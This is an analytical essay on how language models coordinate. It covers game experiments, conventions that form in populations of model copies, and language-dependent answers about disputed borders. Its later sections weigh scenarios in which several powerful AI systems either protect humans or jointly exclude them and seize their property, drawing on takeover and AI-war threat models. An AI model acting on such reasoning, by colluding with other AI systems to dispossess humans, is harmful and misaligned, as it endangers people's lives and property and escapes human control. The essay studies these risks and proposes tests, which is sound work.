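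With k discs, each player has 2ᵏ sets of choices, so there are 2ᵏ × 2ᵏ = 4ᵏ joint choices. The paper's figure, 2ᵏ⁺¹, is correct only for a single disc. An equilibrium has no contested disc, because either player could avoid the penalty by giving up the disc. Every division on which the players agree is an equilibrium, and there are 2ᵏ of those. A board with five discs has 1,024 joint choices, of which 32 are equilibria.

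The penalty is too small to make a selfish player cautious. For a disc worth 10, claiming it earns 10 if the other player leaves it and loses 2 if both players claim it. Leaving it earns nothing if the other player claims it and loses 2 if neither player claims it. If q is the probability that the other player claims the disc, claiming is worth 10 − 12q on average and leaving is worth −2 + 2q. Claiming is better if q is below 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

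The researchers set GPT-oss-120B against the recorded choices of university students on ten boards. They compared it with a cooperative strategy that gave each disc to the nearer player and a greedy one that claimed every disc. The table shows average total payoffs when the students faced each opponent.

| First player | First player's payoff | Student's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
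| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Cooperative strategy | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Greedy strategy | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

Two greedy players would lose 20.8 each, so the discs must have been worth 104 in total. Pairs of students collected about half of that, and a student paired with GPT-oss-120B did better than one paired with another student. But a simple rule, which gave each disc to the nearer player, earned more for both sides than the model did.

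GPT-oss-120B cooperated, but that does not mean it gave weight to the other player's payoff. The greedy strategy's results imply that the students claimed only about 53 per cent of the discs' value, well below the 86 per cent that would make claiming unprofitable. A selfish model that exploited this could have taken far more. When the researchers told GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff, it earned 27.3 and the student 31.5, slightly less for both than without the instruction. The model may have failed to find a way to exploit its partner, or it may have treated nearness as the natural way to share the board regardless of its goal.

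The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned nearly as much as the larger model, but students facing it averaged only 18.8, compared with 32.0 against the larger one. More reasoning effort again made little difference. In all these games, the students chose before the model did and could not react to it, so the results cannot show whether people would give way to a model that kept claiming more.

### Players with different interests, and teams

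In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested newer models on games where the players want to match but prefer different options. In one example, matching on A pays the first player 3 and the second 2, and matching on B reverses the payoffs. Schelling's heads-and-tails puzzle had the same structure. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each chooses its preferred option 60 per cent of the time. They match 48 per cent of the time and earn an average of 1.2 each.

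The researchers scored the joint payoff so that this random equilibrium counts as 0, the best possible result as 1 and the worst as −1. In the example, a match earns the two players 5 in total, so a score of 0.5 means that they match 74 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna, from OpenAI, scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in this type of game and in two others that tempt players to act selfishly. Gemma 4 e4B, a small Google model, scored −0.88 in this type. In the example, that score would mean that copies of the model matched only 6 per cent of the time, because each kept choosing the outcome that favoured it.

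In games that reward different choices, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, while several of the small models scored below −0.5. The researchers had one copy play as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, and the stronger models probably used those labels to choose differently. With identical prompts, two copies could not differ so reliably, since neither would have a reason to take one role over the other. Human players in Cooper's experiment similarly used the order of play to decide who should get more. The older models may therefore have had trouble choosing differently partly because both copies received the same prompt.

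The other leading model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game. The remaining eleven models were much smaller, and their size did not predict how well they did. The small models' scores fell in games between teams of two or three agents, and with three actions to choose from, nearly all scored no better than the random benchmark. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two leading models out of the team games because of cost, so it isn't clear whether a stronger model would have the same difficulty.

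### Conventions that groups of models develop

A border often becomes obvious only after neighbours have lived with it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how groups of models develop a convention from experience, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. In each trial, 24 copies of one model were repeatedly paired at random, and each copy chose one of ten letters. A pair gained points if both copies chose the same letter and lost points otherwise. Each copy could see its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a group.

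At first, most pairs of copies failed to match. Then one letter spread until every copy used it, usually within 15 rounds. The same thing happened with groups of 200 copies and with all 26 letters. Each copy had an incentive only to match its next partner, not to get the whole group to agree. Once a group had settled on a letter, its copies kept using it.

Some letters won much more often than others. With the full alphabet, groups always settled on A, which individual copies already preferred. More surprisingly, groups also favoured certain letters when single copies had no clear preference at the start. For one pair of letters, M and Q, the bias came from how copies reacted to their experience. A copy that had played M, then Q, and failed to match both times went back to M 85 per cent of the time. A copy that had played Q, then M, and failed both times went back to Q only 45 per cent of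 the time. Over many encounters, that difference pulled the whole group towards one letter.

Testing one model on its own may therefore not predict where a group of copies will settle. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), a follow-up study, found that interaction could strengthen individual preferences, reverse them or create new ones. These effects did not grow steadily with the number of agents, so an experiment with 20 copies may be a poor guide to a population of thousands.

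Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a settled convention could change. They added copies that always used the other letter. The whole group switched only once the number of these copies passed a threshold. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent of the group. Among the models it varied, and it was higher for overturning conventions that groups were likely to adopt in the first place.

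These results support the idea that a line can last because everyone expects everyone else to keep using it. But every letter was equally good for every copy, and no copy lost anything when the group changed. Neighbours in a border dispute can lose land, and a convention that favoured one side might be harder to establish or easier to upset. The prompt also asked each copy to predict a player's next choice as an outside observer.

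### What models say about disputed territory

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) used real territorial disputes, whereas none of the games used a real border. The researchers built BorderLines, a set of questions about which claimant each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, written in English and in the claimants' languages. They tested GPT-4 and several older models and compared the answers with a list of which country controlled each place.

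GPT-4 named the country controlling a disputed territory 77 per cent of the time when the question was in that country's language, and 63 per cent of the time when it was in a rival claimant's. Its answer on who owned Crimea was Russia when the question was in Russian and Ukraine when it was in Ukrainian. Two copies of the same model could therefore give conflicting answers about a border because their users spoke different languages.

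Asking GPT-4 to answer as a United Nations peacekeeper roughly halved the average gap between its answers in different languages. For Crimea, it answered "Ukraine" in both languages. But the instruction to be neutral created a disagreement over the Golan Heights. GPT-4 had answered the plain question with "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, but as a peacekeeper it answered "Israel" in Hebrew and "Syria" in Arabic.

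Models newer than GPT-4 have similar problems. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found that 15 took inconsistent positions in Chinese and English. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini had perfect scores in both languages, while Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in both. A model that gives the same answer in every language may still disagree with a rival company's model.

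American and Chinese models disagree most on territorial questions. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) measured the gap between the two groups on several topics, including the dominance of the dollar (0.14 on its scale), the South China Sea (1.08) and Taiwan (1.50). Two models that both answer "Paris" when asked for a city may give different answers when asked where one country ends.

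Giving models common evidence may help them answer consistently. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) had GPT-4o compare the arguments in documents about each BorderLines dispute before answering. Its answers were more consistent across languages than when it received the documents alone. Negotiators benefit similarly when they agree on which maps to use, as Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan did.

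All these border studies asked models who owns a place, but none asked two models to agree on a line. A model could name different owners in different languages and still choose the same river as a compromise. To test this, researchers would have to give models Schelling's map of two armies, or the map of a real dispute, and reward them for choosing the same line.

### Stakes and power

The models in these games played for points that existed only in the prompt, whereas student participants took their winnings home. A model's choice therefore shows how it responds to a description of a game, which may differ from what it would do if defeat meant losing computing power, money or the chance to finish its task. A system trained with rewards for winning resources might also behave very differently from the GPT-oss models, which roughly shared the discs.

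As in the experiments with students, the players had equal power, so the results say little about what a much stronger system would accept.

Copies of a model at work would rarely receive identical prompts, because they would have different users, instructions, memories and tools. When Ballestero and colleagues gave copies different personas, based on the age, job and education of their human participants, the copies agreed less often and their choices moved closer to the human pattern. Two copies working for rival governments might differ even more.

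Familiarity with the published answers could also make the models look better at coordinating than they are. Schelling's book and the later experiments are well known, so the training data probably include answers such as heads, Grand Central Station and equal shares. A new map with unfamiliar landmarks would be a harder test, especially if the two models received different descriptions of it.

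## What would lead AI systems to settle on a line that protects humans

In these experiments the models chose cities, letters and discs, and no choice put anyone's life or property at risk. Suppose instead that several AI systems control much of the world's industry and many of its weapons, that none could defeat the rest, and that all would rather not fight. They have signed no treaty, but each can see what the others seize and what they leave alone, and so forms an expectation about whose lives and property are off limits.

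A human-inclusive boundary divides parties instead of land. It separates those whose lives, property and standing can be taken from those whom others leave alone, and it puts humans in the protected group. As on the 100-kilometre strip, any of several lines would keep the peace, provided that all the systems expect the same one.

If one system could overpower everybody, it would have no one to coordinate with, and focal points would not matter. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats such a system as a real possibility and adds that several systems might become one by merging or by jointly building a successor. Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, expects otherwise in *The case for AI property rights*. He puts the chance of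 a runaway "software intelligence explosion" at 5 to 10 per cent, but calls the data behind such estimates extremely noisy.

### Five places to draw the line

The table compares five lines that AI systems might settle on. The entries are judgements, since nobody has observed AI systems choosing among them.

| Who is protected | Uniqueness | Precedent | Ease of observation | Cost to an AI system | Rival readings |
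|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who now has legal standing | One list per country | Strong | Good, through public registers | Leaves the system itself outside | Laws differ and change |
| All humans and AI systems | Clear for humans, less so for AI | Strong for humans only | Good in person, poor online | Gives up what humans own | What counts as one AI system |
| All sentient beings | One principle, no visible edge | Weak | No agreed test | Very high | Very many |
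| Parties able to retaliate | A matter of degree | Strong | Poor without a fight | Low at first, but all must stay armed | How much damage is enough |
| AI systems only | Apparently sharp | Treatment of animals and conquered peoples | Perhaps good among AI systems | Conflict with humans | Obsolete systems, mixed firms |

Existing law has the longest record, and it already covers parties that are not human, since companies can own property and sue. But an AI system that adopted today's law word for word would protect its owner and not itself. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes changing this by letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring claims for harm. Law can also exclude people, as it did when American courts protected slaveholders' property and treated enslaved people as part of it.

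A line around all humans and all AI systems is clearer on the human side than on the AI side. Humans have no close living relatives to confuse them with, although a digital copy of a person's brain would be a hard case. For AI systems, nobody has settled whether a thousand copies of a model are one party or a thousand. If each copy has its own claim, a system could enlarge its share by copying itself.

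Sentience, the capacity to feel, may be the most appealing of the five principles, but it is probably the hardest to coordinate on. Two systems could sincerely adopt it, yet one might spare fish while the other did not. They might even disagree about whether either of them was sentient.

The ability to retaliate is a difference of degree, which Schelling thought made a poor stopping place. It is also hard to observe. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that AI capabilities are very hard to measure, so the parties may learn who can hurt whom only by fighting. A line based on the ability to retaliate might protect humans at first but exclude them as machines improved. Humans might also stay protected longer than their strength suggests, since insurgents have often inflicted heavy losses on stronger enemies.

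"AI systems only" looks simpler than any of these, but it is less clear how it applies to a company with human shareholders and AI managers, or to an old model that no longer does any work. Those hard cases matter only if the systems think of them before they act.

### A game about inclusion

Two AI systems must each decide, without an agreement, whether to treat humans as protected. If both include humans, each gains 10. If both exclude them along the same line, they divide what humans own, and each gains 10 + g. If their choices differ, they clash over who may take what and gain nothing.

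Suppose that one system thinks the other will include humans with probability p. Including humans is then worth 10p on average, and excluding them is worth (10 + g)(1 − p). Inclusion pays only if

p > (10 + g)/(20 + g).

When g is 0, the threshold is 0.5. When g is 20, so that exclusion triples each system's gain, the threshold rises to 0.75. Protecting humans and excluding them are both equilibria whatever the size of g, because a system that departs from either one alone gets nothing. AI systems could therefore go on protecting humans even though both would gain by jointly excluding them, but each would need to be fairly sure that the other would protect humans too.

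The calculation assumes there is only one way to exclude humans. The systems might protect only AI systems, only parties able to retaliate, only those that still do useful work, only those that coordinate better than any human could, or only those that run their own data centres. If these five lines are equally plausible and an excluding system picks one at random, two excluders match one time in five. With g at 20, exclusion is worth 30(1 − p)/5, or 6(1 − p), and the threshold falls to 6/16, or 0.375. A system could then favour including humans even if it thought the other would probably exclude them.

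A line that protects humans is then like the single prize of 9 beside two prizes of 10. Human players did not reliably choose the 9, so AI systems may not settle on a line that is unique but less profitable.

Rival lines can also weaken inclusion. If the systems that include humans are split equally among three lines, which are existing law, all humans and AI systems, and all sentient beings, they match only one time in three. Against five lines of exclusion, the threshold rises back to about 0.64. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because a system that spares everyone with legal standing and a system that spares all humans would leave most of the same people alone and clash only over cases that one line covers and the other doesn't. Still, people who want an inclusive line have a reason to agree on one version of it.

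### If "AI systems only" stands out

Five lines of exclusion lower the threshold only if none is more obvious than the others. If everyone who thinks of excluding humans thinks first of "AI systems only", the other four lines have no effect and the threshold returns to 0.75.

In intermediate cases, a share s of the excluding systems would choose "AI systems only". Suppose this is the most likely line of exclusion. If g is 20, a system that chooses it has an expected payoff of 30s(1 − p), so including humans has the higher expected payoff if p is above 3s/(1 + 3s).

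| Excluding systems that choose "AI systems only" | Probability needed for inclusion to pay |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.375 |
| 33% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.75 |

If more than a third of the AI systems that would exclude humans would choose the line between humans and AI, a system needs better than even odds that the other will include humans before it includes them itself. How much that line stands out may therefore matter as much as how much there is to take from humans.

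Assadi names "only for AIs" as one of three obvious alternatives to the present system of property, but doubts that it is the natural dividing line. Mixed groups of humans and AI systems could just as easily form on each side of a dispute. Current models also share much of human culture, and Assadi finds their values closer to his own than the average person's are. In his view, the distinction between humans and AI systems would become salient mainly if people denied AI systems any rights and so gave them a common grievance, as slaveholders did with the people they enslaved.

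Experiments have tested a small part of this. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 language-model agents into two arbitrary groups and had them share out points between pairs of recipients. Each agent chose one of 13 divisions, with the most even ones in the middle. When both groups consisted of agents, they favoured their own group. When the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism disappeared and they chose divisions near the middle. The favouritism could return when an agent was unsure whether the other party was human.

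The result is somewhat encouraging because the models did not treat "human" as a reason to take more. But the protection depends on an AI system recognizing that it is dealing with a person, which may be hard when the person communicates through a screen or another AI system. The agents were also dividing points, so the experiment does not show what they would do with real resources, such as a power station.

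Two studies of writing are less reassuring. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had language models choose among products and academic papers based on descriptions written by people or by models, and the models tended to prefer those with model-written descriptions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed those results and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. The models therefore seem to favour machine writing over human writing, rather than one company's models over another's. Preferring a style of prose is very different from deciding whose property to respect, but it is an example of different models favouring the same side of the line between humans and machines without coordinating.

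### Would different minds notice the same boundaries?

Some writers expect a more protective line to stand out. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Andrew Critch (2022) calls boundaries a key concept missing from utility theory. His later post, *acausal normalcy*, describes a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. Examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall and a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side.

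Critch's argument is close to Schelling's. Anyone who considers the rule "ask before you enter" can easily imagine many others considering it too, because a fence is a fact about the world. This is harder to imagine for a rule about following this season's fashions, which has no such basis. Critch applies this argument to civilisations that have no contact with one another and can only reason about what the others would accept, which is what "acausal" means here. A common rule becomes a focal point for what everyone should do, which makes it more common.

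This may sound circular, but Critch points out that such reasoning can come to an end, using a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x mean "every system respects the line", and let □x mean "x can be proved". Suppose it is known that the systems will respect the line if they can prove that a proof of x would make x true. In symbols, □(□x → x) → x. The conclusion x then follows in a few steps:

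1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well, by ordinary logic.
2. A proof of x would therefore provide a proof of □x → x.
3. By the systems' rule, that proof would make x true, so □x → x.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof of □x → x.
5. By the same rule, x is true.

The lemma shows how parties can rely on one another without an endless chain of "I will if you will", but it does not determine which line they settle on. The same steps work for a line under which every system spares only other AI systems. They also require systems that can prove things about one another's behaviour, and Assadi observes that neural networks are opaque even to themselves.

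*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* supports Critch with arguments from evolution and game theory about why boundaries tend to survive. More broadly, different minds may form similar concepts because they learn about the same world. Treating a body as a unit with an inside and an outside probably helps any system predict living things, and models that learn from human writing also learn ideas such as trespass and theft. But AI systems that share these concepts with people may still make different choices. Aharon and colleagues found that models can agree with one another on an answer that few people would choose.

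A more serious difficulty is that a system needs a clear concept of "human" to exclude humans as much as to protect them. People can see that a hen has a skin and still eat hens. Critch's boundaries explain why a limit might be easy to recognise once someone has decided that the creature inside it counts, but they do little to settle which creatures count.

Critch writes in a post on acausal norms that these norms are probably not so compelling that AI systems would automatically discover and obey them, and that they do not solve the problem of AI safety. The researcher Wei Dai replied that most of the civilisations might consist of badly designed AI, whose norms would be hard to guess. Dai also asked why advanced minds would keep norms at all when they could merge their goals into one. Critch answered that merging also means crossing boundaries, which is risky because each party must decide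 how far to let the other in and whether the other has exaggerated what it wants. This is a good reason to expect boundaries between AI systems, but the argument does not include humans as one of the parties.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *acausal normalcy* argued that more powerful beings have less interest in cooperating. The commenter thought that a being's uncertainty about how its power ranks against others' would restrain it somewhat, but probably not enough to cancel the advantage of being powerful.

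### Fear of being next

The economist Robin Hanson puts more weight on law than on shared concepts or values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that people already use trade, contracts, courts and treaties to live in peace with foreigners whose values differ from theirs. These methods depend on commitments and on checking what others do. The parties must know what behaviour to expect and be able to translate each other's language, but they don't have to want the same things. Hanson adds that even people whose work had lost its value could provide for many descendants from modest savings, if their property stayed secure.

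Assadi argues that AI systems would keep human property secure even once they no longer needed human work, because the security of property is itself a focal point and each system would fear that its own property would be taken next. Similarly, the other American states could take Alaska's wealth, which Assadi puts at roughly a trillion dollars, and could change the law to allow it. Assadi argues that they refrain mainly because taking it would make everyone else wonder whose property was safe.

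This fear lowers the gain from exclusion. Suppose a system that helps dispossess humans has a probability r of later losing everything to the same kind of reasoning, and systems that include humans run no such risk. With g at 20, matching on exclusion is then worth 30(1 − r) instead of 30. If r is one-half, it is worth 15, and the threshold for inclusion falls from 0.75 to 0.6. If r is above two-thirds, matching on exclusion is worth less than matching on inclusion. Even then, the systems could get stuck excluding humans, because each would still do so if it were sure enough that the other would.

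In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), host Daniel Filan doubted that r would be large. He suggested that AI systems could protect every party that does something useful and exclude those that don't, so a weak but useful system would have little to fear. Assadi replied that such a system will one day be obsolete too, and will then be in the same position as the humans it helped dispossess.

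Filan then imagined a group of AI systems that would never become obsolete and made up 60 per cent of the workforce. Assadi thought that the other 40 per cent might strike or demand higher wages if they saw what had happened to humans. They could also destroy their own computers before anyone took them. But the dominant systems could run more copies of themselves on captured computers, which gives them a motive that most human conquerors lack. Assadi conceded that it is an open question whether those computers would be easy to destroy.

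The argument is strongest when there are many kinds of AI system, progress continues and no group feels safe. It is weaker if the strongest systems can upgrade themselves indefinitely. Assadi tentatively put the risk of an outcome such as human extinction at about 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. These are personal guesses, and nobody has tested whether AI systems reason this way about being next.

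### A party to the line, or a third party?

A line can keep the peace among the strong without protecting anyone else. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* describes a scenario in which two AI systems respect each other's property but take everything that humans own. Neither would have to conclude that the other is a thief, just as someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer robs the neighbours. The post *on owning galaxies* makes the same objection, that AI systems might recognise one another's property but humans "wouldn't be parties to their agreements". A human example is the European empires that respected one another's colonial borders while conquering the people who lived within them.

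Assadi replies that people do not trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Humans can understand at least simple offers from AI systems. Amazon does not seize the stall of a man who sells ice cream on a beach, even though he knows nothing of its corporate structure or software. On this account, parties take part in whatever kinds of exchange they can understand, as long as they began under the same system of property.

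But the ice-cream seller is protected by police and courts that Amazon does not control. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* describes a hypothetical city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the large decisions. The humans in that city would soon hold the real power regardless of the law. The example assumes an enormous gap in ability, but humans would most need protection if the gap between them and AIs were that large.

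Filan pressed the point about animals further, arguing that a pig may not understand contracts but does want to stay alive, and that people kill pigs without worrying that AI systems will follow their example. Assadi answered that animals do not respect one another's lives, and that most people have never considered how AI might one day treat them. The second answer is better, because fear of being next depends on what a stronger party might do later, so it should not matter whether the weaker party respects others' lives. If AI systems think about their successors more than people think about theirs, they may worry about the example they set in a way that people have not, but this is a guess about systems that do not exist yet.

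Both sides also appeal to the history of conquest. *on owning galaxies* cites the Spanish seizure of Aztec gold. Assadi responds that conquerors seldom took everything, noting that members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles and some Indian princes kept their lands under British rule. Tasmania, where settlers and disease destroyed almost all of the Aboriginal population in the nineteenth century, comes closest to the outcome critics fear. Assadi attributes this to an unusually wide technological gap and the lack of any shared legal system.

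But these examples offer limited comfort, because the ability to negotiate may save human lives without saving human property, and a human-inclusive boundary is supposed to protect both. Thomas Jefferson's policy towards Native Americans, for example, was to encourage them to farm more intensively and then acquire most of the land they had used for hunting. Assadi considers the policy economically rational, though not just.

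Goldstein adds that limits in war often depend on symmetry, as when each side spares the other's cities because it has cities of its own. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, and their data centres may stand in human towns. Goldstein illustrates the danger with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is the better choice only if the probability that the other side will also show it is above one-half. Without familiar limits, neither side has much reason to be that confident.

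### Making the protective line clearer

People have an advantage over Schelling's commanders because they can change the situation before anyone has to choose. Many of the proposals try to make it easier to expect that humans will be included, to blur the line between humans and AI, or to reduce the gain from crossing it. The proposals have drawbacks, and some conflict with each other.

Consistent practice is the most direct way to create a precedent. If courts spent decades enforcing contracts between people and AI systems just as they enforce contracts between people, each system would have a record it could use to predict how the others would behave. One conspicuous breach could undo much of that precedent. Assadi argues that President Andrew Jackson gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises when he abandoned treaties with the Cherokee. Filan worried that AI systems could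 start a similar chain of events. If each of 200 systems had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the others punished it or joined in.

The law also needs a clear definition of "human", since rival readings split the parties who want to include humans. It could state that every living human is protected, with or without documents, and specify who decides hard cases such as brain copies. A definition based on both biology and intelligence could fail in the same way as the Andean treaty that defined the border by both peaks and waters. Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests adding a reliable way for people to show that they are human when they deal with AI systems remotely. It would have to work for people without passports or smartphones.

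Hanson recommends making the distinction between "them" and "us" less salient than other distinctions. Humans and AI systems would live intermingled, so that many alliances included both, and would use the same institutions to keep the peace within and between the two groups. In the inclusion game, this would lower the share of excluders who think first of "AI systems only". Cutting that share from 90 to 30 per cent would lower the threshold from about 0.73 to 0.47. Shared institutions could also reduce g. If the same registers, courts and markets secure both human and AI property, an AI system that removes humans from them may damage the records that support its own claims.

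Goldstein's advice partly conflicts with this. Goldstein suggests replacing the missing symmetries with a clear division between civilian and military AI, or even a territory for AI systems in a place such as Antarctica. Another idea, which goes back to the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers, so that both sides know what they would lose by attacking. A border around an AI territory would be easy to see and might stop a war from spreading. But it would also give AI systems a homeland and make the line between them and humans more obvious than any other. Such a border seems better suited to limiting a war than to preventing one.

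Goldstein also proposes tying AI systems to existing countries, which fits Hanson's approach better, and building them in many different ways to make it harder for them to act together. But systems that cannot predict one another may fail to agree on protecting humans as well as on a way to exclude them.

Giving AI systems property also has drawbacks. Assadi expects AI systems to end up owning most of the world's wealth in any case, and thinks a model such as Claude 4.5 Opus should not have property rights, because it lacks goals that persist across settings. Filan asked why a company would pay to build a system that could keep its wages. Assadi suggested that the company could hold a share in the system's earnings, or train the system to hand them over willingly. Filan replied that if companies can train systems to do that, they can presumably train them to leave humans alone, which would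 make property rights much less important.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues, in reply to Hanson, that a world economy aimed above all at pleasing us would be far better than one that merely traded with us under fair laws. The two aims are compatible. Assadi expects the values of AI systems to drift over generations, even if the first systems are well disposed. A clear line would matter most after that drift, when good intentions no longer kept humans safe.

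Researchers could test some of these ideas now. They could give models from different companies the five candidate lines, unlabelled and in random order, and reward them for choosing the same one. They could then raise the gain from excluding humans, describe the parties as intermingled or separate, and record when the models stopped including humans. Some versions would need to describe the parties without the words "human" and "AI", since developers train their models to give reassuring answers about people. If models protected a weak third party only when they were told it was human, that would reflect this training rather than a general tendency to settle on inclusive lines.
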